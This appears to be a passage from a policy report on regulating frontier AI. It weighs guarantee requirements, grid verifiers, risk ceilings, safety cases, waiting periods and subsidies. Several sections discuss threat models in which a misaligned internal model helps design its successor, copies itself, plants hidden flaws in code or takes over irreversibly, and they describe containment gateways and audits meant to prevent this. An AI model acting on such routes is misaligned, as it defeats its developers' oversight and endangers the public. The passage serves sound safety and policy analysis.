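Toh and Jain propose three levels of access to AI. They would assign each system to the highest level indicated by its capability, autonomy, field of use or declared purpose, so a developer could not get looser treatment for a powerful model by calling it educational. This approach makes sense for deciding who may use a model, because a company can check its customers' identities regardless of what the model does.

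The same combination would not work for a guarantee requirement, because it would again cover frontier chatbots, whose developers cannot supply the guarantee. Of the three criteria, use, capability and compute, only the first selects systems for which a proof is often possible. Capability and compute are better triggers for duties that developers of general-purpose models can fulfil.

#### When a person presses the button

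A rule based on how AI is used must also address systems whose commands a person approves. If the law covered only AI systems that act on their own, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve every command. After a thousand good suggestions, that employee may approve the next without thinking. Rafy lists this automation bias among the factors that affect a grid's safety.

Toh and Jain rate autonomy on a five-step scale, from a system that only answers questions to one that can acquire resources and change its own deployment. A regulator could use such a scale to decide how quickly a system needs a human check, but the scale would be a poor test for whether a grid needs a verifier, because a bad switching command does the same damage whether or not a person approved it. The law could require every command to a covered switch or pump to pass the verifier, regardless of who or what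 produced it.

This rule would also deal with employees who bring their own tools. An engineer in a control room might ask a chatbot on a phone which line to switch off and then type the command by hand. The AI Act addresses such misuse by making a company that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use take on the duties of the system's provider, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. But a regulator may never learn about the phone. The verifier would stop a dangerous command even if nobody knew where it came from.

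This approach offers less protection where the work consists of judgement. A drug pump can block an excessive dose, but if a doctor relies on a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, the pump will still deliver a normal dose of the wrong drug. Hospitals would still need rules about which tools their staff may consult.

### Harm that begins outside the covered uses

Critics object that guaranteed safe AI does not address the most serious risks, and limiting the law to a few uses strengthens this objection. A general-purpose model can contribute to a catastrophe in an ordinary conversation, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The law would not count that conversation as a high-stakes deployment, so no verifier would check it.

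Uses that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in large numbers. The Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* projects that millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries will join Britain's power system within a decade, with as much flexibility as several large power plants. One car charger can't threaten the grid, but if a million chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each stopped at the same moment, demand would fall by 7,000 MW. A law could address this by requiring a guarantee when one company's software controls more than a certain total amount of power. It would still miss many small companies that use the same AI model and make the same mistake at the same time.

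#### Models that never leave the developer

A rule about deployment outside the company would not cover a model that the developer uses only for internal research. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system may fail to adopt the goals its developers intended, even if they specified those goals correctly. If such a model helped to design its successor or gained access to the company's computers, people could lose control of it before any customer used it.

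A legislature could classify AI research by frontier models as a high-stakes use. The developer might then have to prove that no program written by the model can reach the internet or copy the model's parameters except through a gateway that checks each request. Such a proof is feasible in principle because the claim is about software. Containing AI agents is one aim of ARIA's cybersecurity projects.

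However, containment would block only some routes. The company runs the model to use its results, so a flaw hidden in code for the next model would pass through the approved route. Reviewers would have to find it, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. ARIA acknowledges that its own plans depend on similar help, and treats it as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

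Toh and Jain would also ban building or deploying any system above a set level of capability. The ban would cover internal models, but it doesn't require guarantees. Requiring guarantees only for high-stakes uses therefore leaves most of the risk inside frontier companies to other laws.

#### Whether secure infrastructure is enough

Proponents reply that verified infrastructure limits the damage any unverified model can do. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that it would make civilisation much more resilient to accidents, misuse and rogue AI. Such infrastructure has an important advantage over a rule for developers, because it works wherever a model comes from. A power grid that rejects dangerous commands will reject them from a downloaded Chinese model as well as an American one.

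ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives the example of a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires, but now often send their data over the internet, where attackers can reach it. Dalrymple proposed proving that the software guarding these connections is secure. In the American military programme that Ammann cites, verified components withstood long attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

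The verifier from the grid example needs this protection too. Its guarantee holds only if every command passes through it, so the proof doesn't apply if an intruder can reach the switches by another route. A verified firewall would close some of those routes. Neither the verifier nor the firewall would help if a new employee had the password to an old control panel that the operator forgot to replace.

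Partial protection may also move an attack instead of preventing it. If nine of ten water companies install verified systems, a criminal who wants money can attack the tenth. The nine still benefit, and a state that wants to disable the whole country's water supply would find that much harder, but the country is not fully protected until the tenth installs one too. This is a better argument for a legal duty on infrastructure owners than for one on AI developers. The owners know their equipment, cannot move it abroad, and would need the protection even if every American frontier model came with a guarantee.

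The reply is much less convincing for harms that do not involve such equipment. Omohundro's DNA synthesis machine, which would make only permitted sequences, could block one route to a biological weapon. It would not stop someone from growing a natural pathogen with a chatbot's advice, and no verifier checks persuasive messages before people read them.

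## What a regulator can require before verifiable designs catch up

A rule limited to high-stakes uses would not require safety guarantees for most frontier models or for most of the work inside the companies that train them. A legislature has five broad options for the rest. They differ mainly in what happens to ordinary models while nobody can build a verifiable model of similar ability.

| Option | What developers must supply | What happens while verifiable designs lag | Likely way to fail |
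|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee now | A proof or proven bound | Frontier work stops | Work moves abroad |
| Guarantee by a deadline | The same, by a fixed date | Ordinary designs stay legal until then | The legislature postpones the date |
| Risk ceiling | Any sound evidence that risk is below a cap | Ordinary designs stay legal if assessors accept the evidence | Assessors underestimate the risk |
| Tests, audits and waiting periods | Results, records and time | Ordinary designs stay legal | A dangerous model passes |
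| Payment | Nothing, but verified systems earn money or orders | Ordinary designs stay legal but lose some of their advantage | The money buys narrow certificates |

### Requiring guarantees at once

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, told the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as the makers of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines do (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023).

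Russell conceded that "safe" is too vague for a legal test and proposed starting with proofs that a system will never cross certain "red lines". These would forbid it to copy itself, break into other computers, divulge classified information, or defame real people. A system that crossed one of these lines would have to be taken off the market immediately. Every copy of an open-weight model would have to register itself and contain code letting the regulator shut it down.

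Russell did not set out what should happen if no developer can supply the proofs, but the comparison with medicines suggests that their systems should stay off the market. A drug without evidence of safety is kept off the market however much its maker has spent on it. An AI developer chose its design, knows more about it than anyone else and expects to profit from it, so it is reasonable for the developer to bear the consequences of not knowing whether the design is safe. Russell also expected such rules to make developers do more research on predictable and controllable systems.

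On this view, the size of the safety tax doesn't matter if the danger is large enough. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports Russell's comparison of AI with nuclear power. People accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown, and might accept a one-in-100-million risk of extinction from AI. Some chief executives put that risk close to one in ten, which is 10 million times higher. Their estimates are opinions rather than measurements, but a developer that thinks them far too high would have to explain why, because it bears the burden of proof.

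Compliance is much harder to prove for some red lines than for others. A gateway that checks every outgoing connection could support a proof that a model cannot copy itself to other computers. To prove that a model never reveals classified information, the verifier would have to recognise every secret in any wording, and so would need to hold the secrets itself. Defamation is harder still because it depends on whether a statement about a person is false. Requiring proof for the last two of these, both among Russell's three examples, would therefore ban chatbots altogether for now.

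Even some people who want to stop the development of superintelligence do not demand a proof of safety. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book calling for such a halt, argues that a proof about an AI's behaviour in the real world is probably impossible even in principle. For example, someone might prove from a circuit diagram that a program cannot change a certain memory cell, but on many real chips a program can flip bits in one row of memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, a flaw known as Rowhammer. This objection counts against a statute that simply tells developers to prove their systems safe, but it does not rule out guarantees that state their assumptions.

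A guarantee requirement is most useful when some designs can already pass, because it steers developers towards them. If no design can pass, the requirement is a ban, and legislators would do better to debate it openly as a ban and decide how long it should last. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes a simpler ban. During a temporary pause, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. They would keep their revenue, and inspectors would only have to check that nobody was training anything. Companies could still store up data and find cheaper ways to run old models. A guarantee requirement that covered use as well as training would be more disruptive, because it would also withdraw the models people already rely on.

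A halt by one country could not last long. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because it learns so much from them. Under the earlier formula for followers, each month of American delay would therefore delay Chinese developers by between a third and two thirds of a month. Those fractions are only a guess implied by the estimates, but the estimates mean the United States would have to bring China into the halt or end it within about a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) rejects a pause altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also believes developers can build AI safely, which is the claim Russell wants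 them to demonstrate.

### A deadline that forces the technology

A legislature could instead make guarantees compulsory from a future date and rely on the deadline to push developers to invent the methods they lack. Congress did this with car exhaust in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, which required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. No mass-produced car could meet these limits at the time.

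| Year | What happened to the deadlines |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Congress sets 1975 for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and 1976 for nitrogen oxides |
| 1973 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpones both by a year, with weaker interim limits |
| 1974 | Congress postpones both by another year, to 1977 and 1978 |
| 1975 | The EPA postpones carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons to 1978 |
| 1977 | Congress sets 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, and weakens the nitrogen oxide limit to a cut of about 75% by 1981 |

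The law's interim limits still led manufacturers to fit most American cars of the 1975 model year with catalytic converters, which turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. New cars met the original limits for those pollutants in the early 1980s, around six years late. The original limit for nitrogen oxides took effect only in the 1990s. Much of the improvement came from the interim limits, because they made manufacturers install converters while the final deadline was repeatedly postponed.

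The first postponement followed a lawsuit. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court weighed the two mistakes the EPA could make. Wrongly refusing an extension might shut down a major carmaker, while wrongly granting one would mean somewhat dirtier air for a year. The court considered wrongly refusing more dangerous. With frontier AI, wrongly granting an extension might be the more dangerous mistake, since a catastrophe could be permanent. But Europe's 16-month delay to its much milder rules for high-risk AI systems suggests that the pressure to postpone would be at least as strong.

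The comparison with cars fails in several other ways. Inventors had been working on catalytic converters since the 1950s, and a main obstacle was the lead in petrol, which ruined the catalyst. The EPA removed that obstacle by ordering large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974. Nobody has a working prototype of a safety guarantee for open-ended conversation, and no similar order from a regulator would produce one.

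Regulators could also measure exhaust in grams per mile, using the same driving test for every car. A safety guarantee has no common unit because it depends on the chosen specification, so a developer could meet a deadline by proving something trivial. Foreign carmakers also had to obey the American limits to sell cars in America, whereas people can download an AI model from abroad.

Another difference is that the carmakers' task hardly changed during the roughly five years Congress gave them. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, AI developers would have 100,000 times as much after five years, and their models would be able to do things that no specification written at the start had covered. Amodei raises a related problem in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), recalling that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's risks would take, so rules written then could have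 imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers.

Deadlines therefore suit the parts of the problem that, like car exhaust, have known functions, measurable limits and a prototype to improve. A legislature could require, for instance, that within two years every AI command to a large electrical switch pass a verifier, and that within four years the verifier also account for the failure of any one power line. Interim duties would matter as much as the final deadline. Developers gain from an extension, so the regulator would also need evidence from others about what is feasible. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. Companies that sell verification tools have an interest in keeping the deadline and could give the regulator a second opinion.

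### A ceiling on estimated risk

A regulator could also limit how much risk a developer may create and accept any sound evidence that the developer stays below that limit. The developer could submit a proof where it has one and other evidence elsewhere, and would normally present both in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Regulators there set goals instead of prescribing exact methods, and operators argue that they meet those goals.

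Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. The top claim might be that a model will not help a novice make a nerve agent. Two claims below it might be that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge and that a filter would block the rest. Each of those would need test results and an explanation of why the results are enough. An inspector can challenge any branch. For the heated tank, the proof would form one branch, and measurements of the thermometer and heater would form another.

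Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers and developers use the term "safety case" but follow little of the method behind it. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly consist of an argument, made just before release, that tests found no dangerous abilities. An aircraft is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence for its safety. In one AI example, the claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack is followed directly by evidence, with no argument for how the evidence supports the claim.

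If managers have already made a decision, a safety case may serve only to justify it, a problem safety engineers call "paper safety". A model that its developer uses internally can also do harm before anyone writes a safety case for its release. A law could address both problems by requiring a first version of the safety case before training starts. This would also encourage verifiable designs, because developers are more likely to choose one if they have to explain their choice of design at the start.

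#### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project thinks a risk ceiling is the best option in principle but hard to run well. Several outside assessors would work inside each frontier company with the same access as employees. Each would estimate the probability that the company's operations in a coming period will lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require the company to keep that average below a cap, for example 1% a month.

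Gan's figures of an 18-month takeoff period and a 75% probability of catastrophe come from the group's worked example. In that example, the probability falls to around 40% with the ceiling in place, while the United States stays ahead of China. This corresponds to roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. These figures are illustrative judgments, and the total risk depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. At 1% a month each, three companies reach a total of 40% after about 17 months. If the ceiling stretched the period to 30 months, the total would be about 60%, and each company's average monthly risk would have to fall below 0.6% to keep the total at 40%.

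Both figures are extremely high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The authors acknowledge this but think even 1% could be very hard to achieve during such rapid change.

The risk ceiling handles the capability gap more flexibly than a guarantee requirement. Ordinary models stay legal if assessors judge their risk low enough, and a safer design gives its developer more room under the ceiling. The AI Futures Project expects that companies will have reason to agree on safer methods that are ten times less efficient. At tenfold annual growth, that inefficiency would cause a one-year delay, which is all the time the group thinks the United States has.

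The main weakness is that somebody has to estimate the risk. The AI Futures Project notes that METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, already has access to several companies but has not put a probability on the risk. There is no long record of accidents to check estimates against, so estimates of 1% and 5% might both look reasonable until a disaster. Companies would press assessors for low estimates. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a rule about computing power. A monthly cap also gives companies little reason to do safety research that will help only years later.

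#### Adding a limit on delay

The American government would want to cap the risk without letting China overtake the US. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when it could promise both. The "deadline" is the longest delay a country can accept at any stage, not a deadline for forcing a technology. Gan sets this delay at 12 months, using the AI Futures Project's estimate.

The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan takes the AI Futures Project's example and works out how productive the research would have to be to lower the risk from 75% to 40% during a one-year pause at the start. The calculation then runs as follows:

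1. Without any new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
2. If a developer devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity. The whole task takes at least 17.2 months.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the country can afford 12 more, so 30 months are available.
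4. If research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

This is only a minimum, because a developer also needs computing power to build the models. Gan describes a policy in which the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the developer can then build new models at the original speed with 12.5% of its computers instead of 50%, and use the rest for more safety research. The policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At 0.69 times, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. At the full fitted productivity, another version of the policy needs only 7.5 months of preparation. Customers then lose 4.1% of the value, and the risk is also 8%.

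A regulator should not read 8% as a forecast, because nobody has measured the productivity of safety research and Gan derived the fitted value from another group's illustrative guess. The model also assumes that assessors can observe the risk and that developers obey. If stronger models made half of the early safety knowledge useless, the year of preparation would no longer be enough, even at the fitted productivity. The values 0.57 and 0.69 do not depend on the assumed 75% risk from full-speed development, since Gan scales the ceiling with that risk and gets the same values for starting risks of 25%, 10% or 5%.

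Under Gan's result, a verifiable design that made the final model half as dangerous would reduce the number of halvings needed from research by one, lowering the minimum productivity from 0.57 to about 0.47. The design would help only if its overhead took less time than it saved.

### What the law requires now

Existing laws demand much less than a ceiling on risk. California came closest to putting the burden of proof on developers with an earlier bill, SB 1047. One version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. In August 2024, after lobbying from the industry, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, changed this to a duty to take "reasonable care". The difference matters when nobody knows whether a model is safe, because a developer can still take all the usual precautions but cannot honestly give an assurance. Governor Gavin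 Newsom vetoed the weaker version the following month.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares SB 1047 with the laws that followed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, place their main duties on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and models above 10^26 training operations. Those developers must publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents. Reports are due within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

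Legislators in both states considered mandatory outside audits and then dropped them. The final laws only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the audit requirement in its law, SB 315. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, also calls for outside evaluation. But a signatory can skip this evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find suitable evaluators.

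None of these laws sets a maximum level of risk, so a developer can comply by describing a danger without removing it. The laws still help prepare for stricter rules, because a regulator needs the information they produce to judge a safety case or specification.

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software flaws in April 2026, White House adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing future models only "after they've been proven safe". But the executive order that followed in June only invited companies to give the government early access to their models.

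On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems. The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The auditors would check whether a company's controls work as intended, which is little evidence of whether those controls are strict enough.

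### Stronger tests and waiting periods

The companies have proposed stricter laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before release, with independent audits every year. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release the model if the evaluation took too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei instead proposes regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Outside experts would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release.

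Only Amodei's version puts any real burden on the developer, but both depend on capable institutions and on tests that can miss rare or hidden failures. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for presenting its main duties as a list when they are a sequence with unstated prerequisites. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it says CAISI needs funding, staff and secure computers before it can take on much more work.

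In November 2026, Amodei added limits on speed. His new outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. He suggests that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project suggests waiting about nine months.

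Such a wait has a greater effect when AI research is moving fast. If a new generation of models takes 90 days to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 16%, and a 75-day wait by at most 83%. If AI shortens the work to 30 days, the same waits lengthen the cycle by at most 47% and 250%. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development could therefore accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect.

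But extra time helps only if safety research makes progress. In Gan's scenario, requiring developers to do research with older models raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. Gan also tested ten assumptions about how safety research works, and the rule's effect on that probability ranged from a 12-point increase to a 36-point fall.

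Minimum shares of computing power did better, lowering the probability by 15 to 71 percentage points across the same ten cases. The AI Futures Project's version would reserve 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so a company that secretly used the safety share to improve its models would pay for the work and give the results to its competitors. The regulator would therefore not have to decide which research counts as safety. However, a fixed share slows development most at the start, when the models are less dangerous.

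### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that these proposals serve the companies that make them. Axios reported in December 2026 (*AI leaders beg*) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has shaped for its own benefit, often by making it harder for new competitors to enter.

The charge is partly right. Anthropic already has evaluators on its premises, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer. A power to reverse releases would also threaten companies that publish their models' weights much more than companies that keep them private, since nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Requiring safety guarantees would raise the same concern more strongly because the fixed costs are high.

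Several features help defend the proposals. Amodei's testing rule would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most small companies, and would include protections against political favouritism. The November plan would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, which a company seeking a federal monopoly would be unlikely to request. Waiting periods also affect the leading company most. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company catching up would not have to wait.

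A company's self-interest in supporting a rule is not evidence that the rule is useless. As the two-developer game showed, a company may sincerely want a law that stops its rivals from cutting corners. Who writes the standards matters more. Sacks praised the White House accord, yet it leaves the signatories to meet regularly and set their own standards. A legislature worried about capture could keep the safety duties and have independent experts define the tests, with published reasons and a right of appeal for small developers.

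### Paying for guarantees

Governments can also make verification more profitable without forbidding anything. In the two-developer game, a developer gains 22 by skipping verification whatever its rival does. It expects 72 instead of 50 if the rival verifies, and 40 instead of 18 if the rival doesn't. A tax credit worth slightly more than 22 would persuade both to verify. The government would pay about 44 in total, or 44% of the market's value, but the credit would be worth paying because the race's expected loss to the public was 200. A law would achieve the same result without the payment, but the credit gives developers no reason to move abroad.

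Government purchasing could have a similar effect. Suppose the government buys only verified systems, and a lone verifier still wins 20% of the remaining sales. The verifier would reach the 44.4% it needs if government orders made up about 31% of the market. Few governments buy that large a share of any general product, but they might for specialised systems such as grid controllers or air traffic software, especially if public utilities followed the same rule.

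OpenAI proposes a weaker version, in which federal agencies would not use frontier systems that have not passed a recognised safety evaluation, or buy products that rely on such systems for sensitive work. The evaluation would cover the system as deployed, including its safeguards. This suits guaranteed safe AI, which also relies on controls around the model, and an agency could ask for a proof instead of a test where feasible. But the agency would first need a recognised standard, and the Institute for Security and Technology lists this purchasing rule among the parts of OpenAI's plan that depend on unstated prerequisites.

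The effect of a tax credit would depend on what it rewards. A credit for money spent on verification would reward spending even if no usable proof resulted, while a credit for each certificate would reward developers for choosing narrow specifications that are easy to prove. A government could avoid some of these problems by publishing the specification itself and promising to buy the first system that meets it.

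Paying for a verifiable design also becomes expensive quickly when the design needs more computation. Suppose an ordinary model costs $1 billion to train. Matching it with a design that needs twice the computation would cost an extra $1 billion, but matching it with a weight-sparse network that needs 100 times the computation would cost an extra $99 billion, and the government would have to pay again for every new generation. A verified gate around an ordinary model adds almost nothing to the training bill, so the government could fund one for far less.
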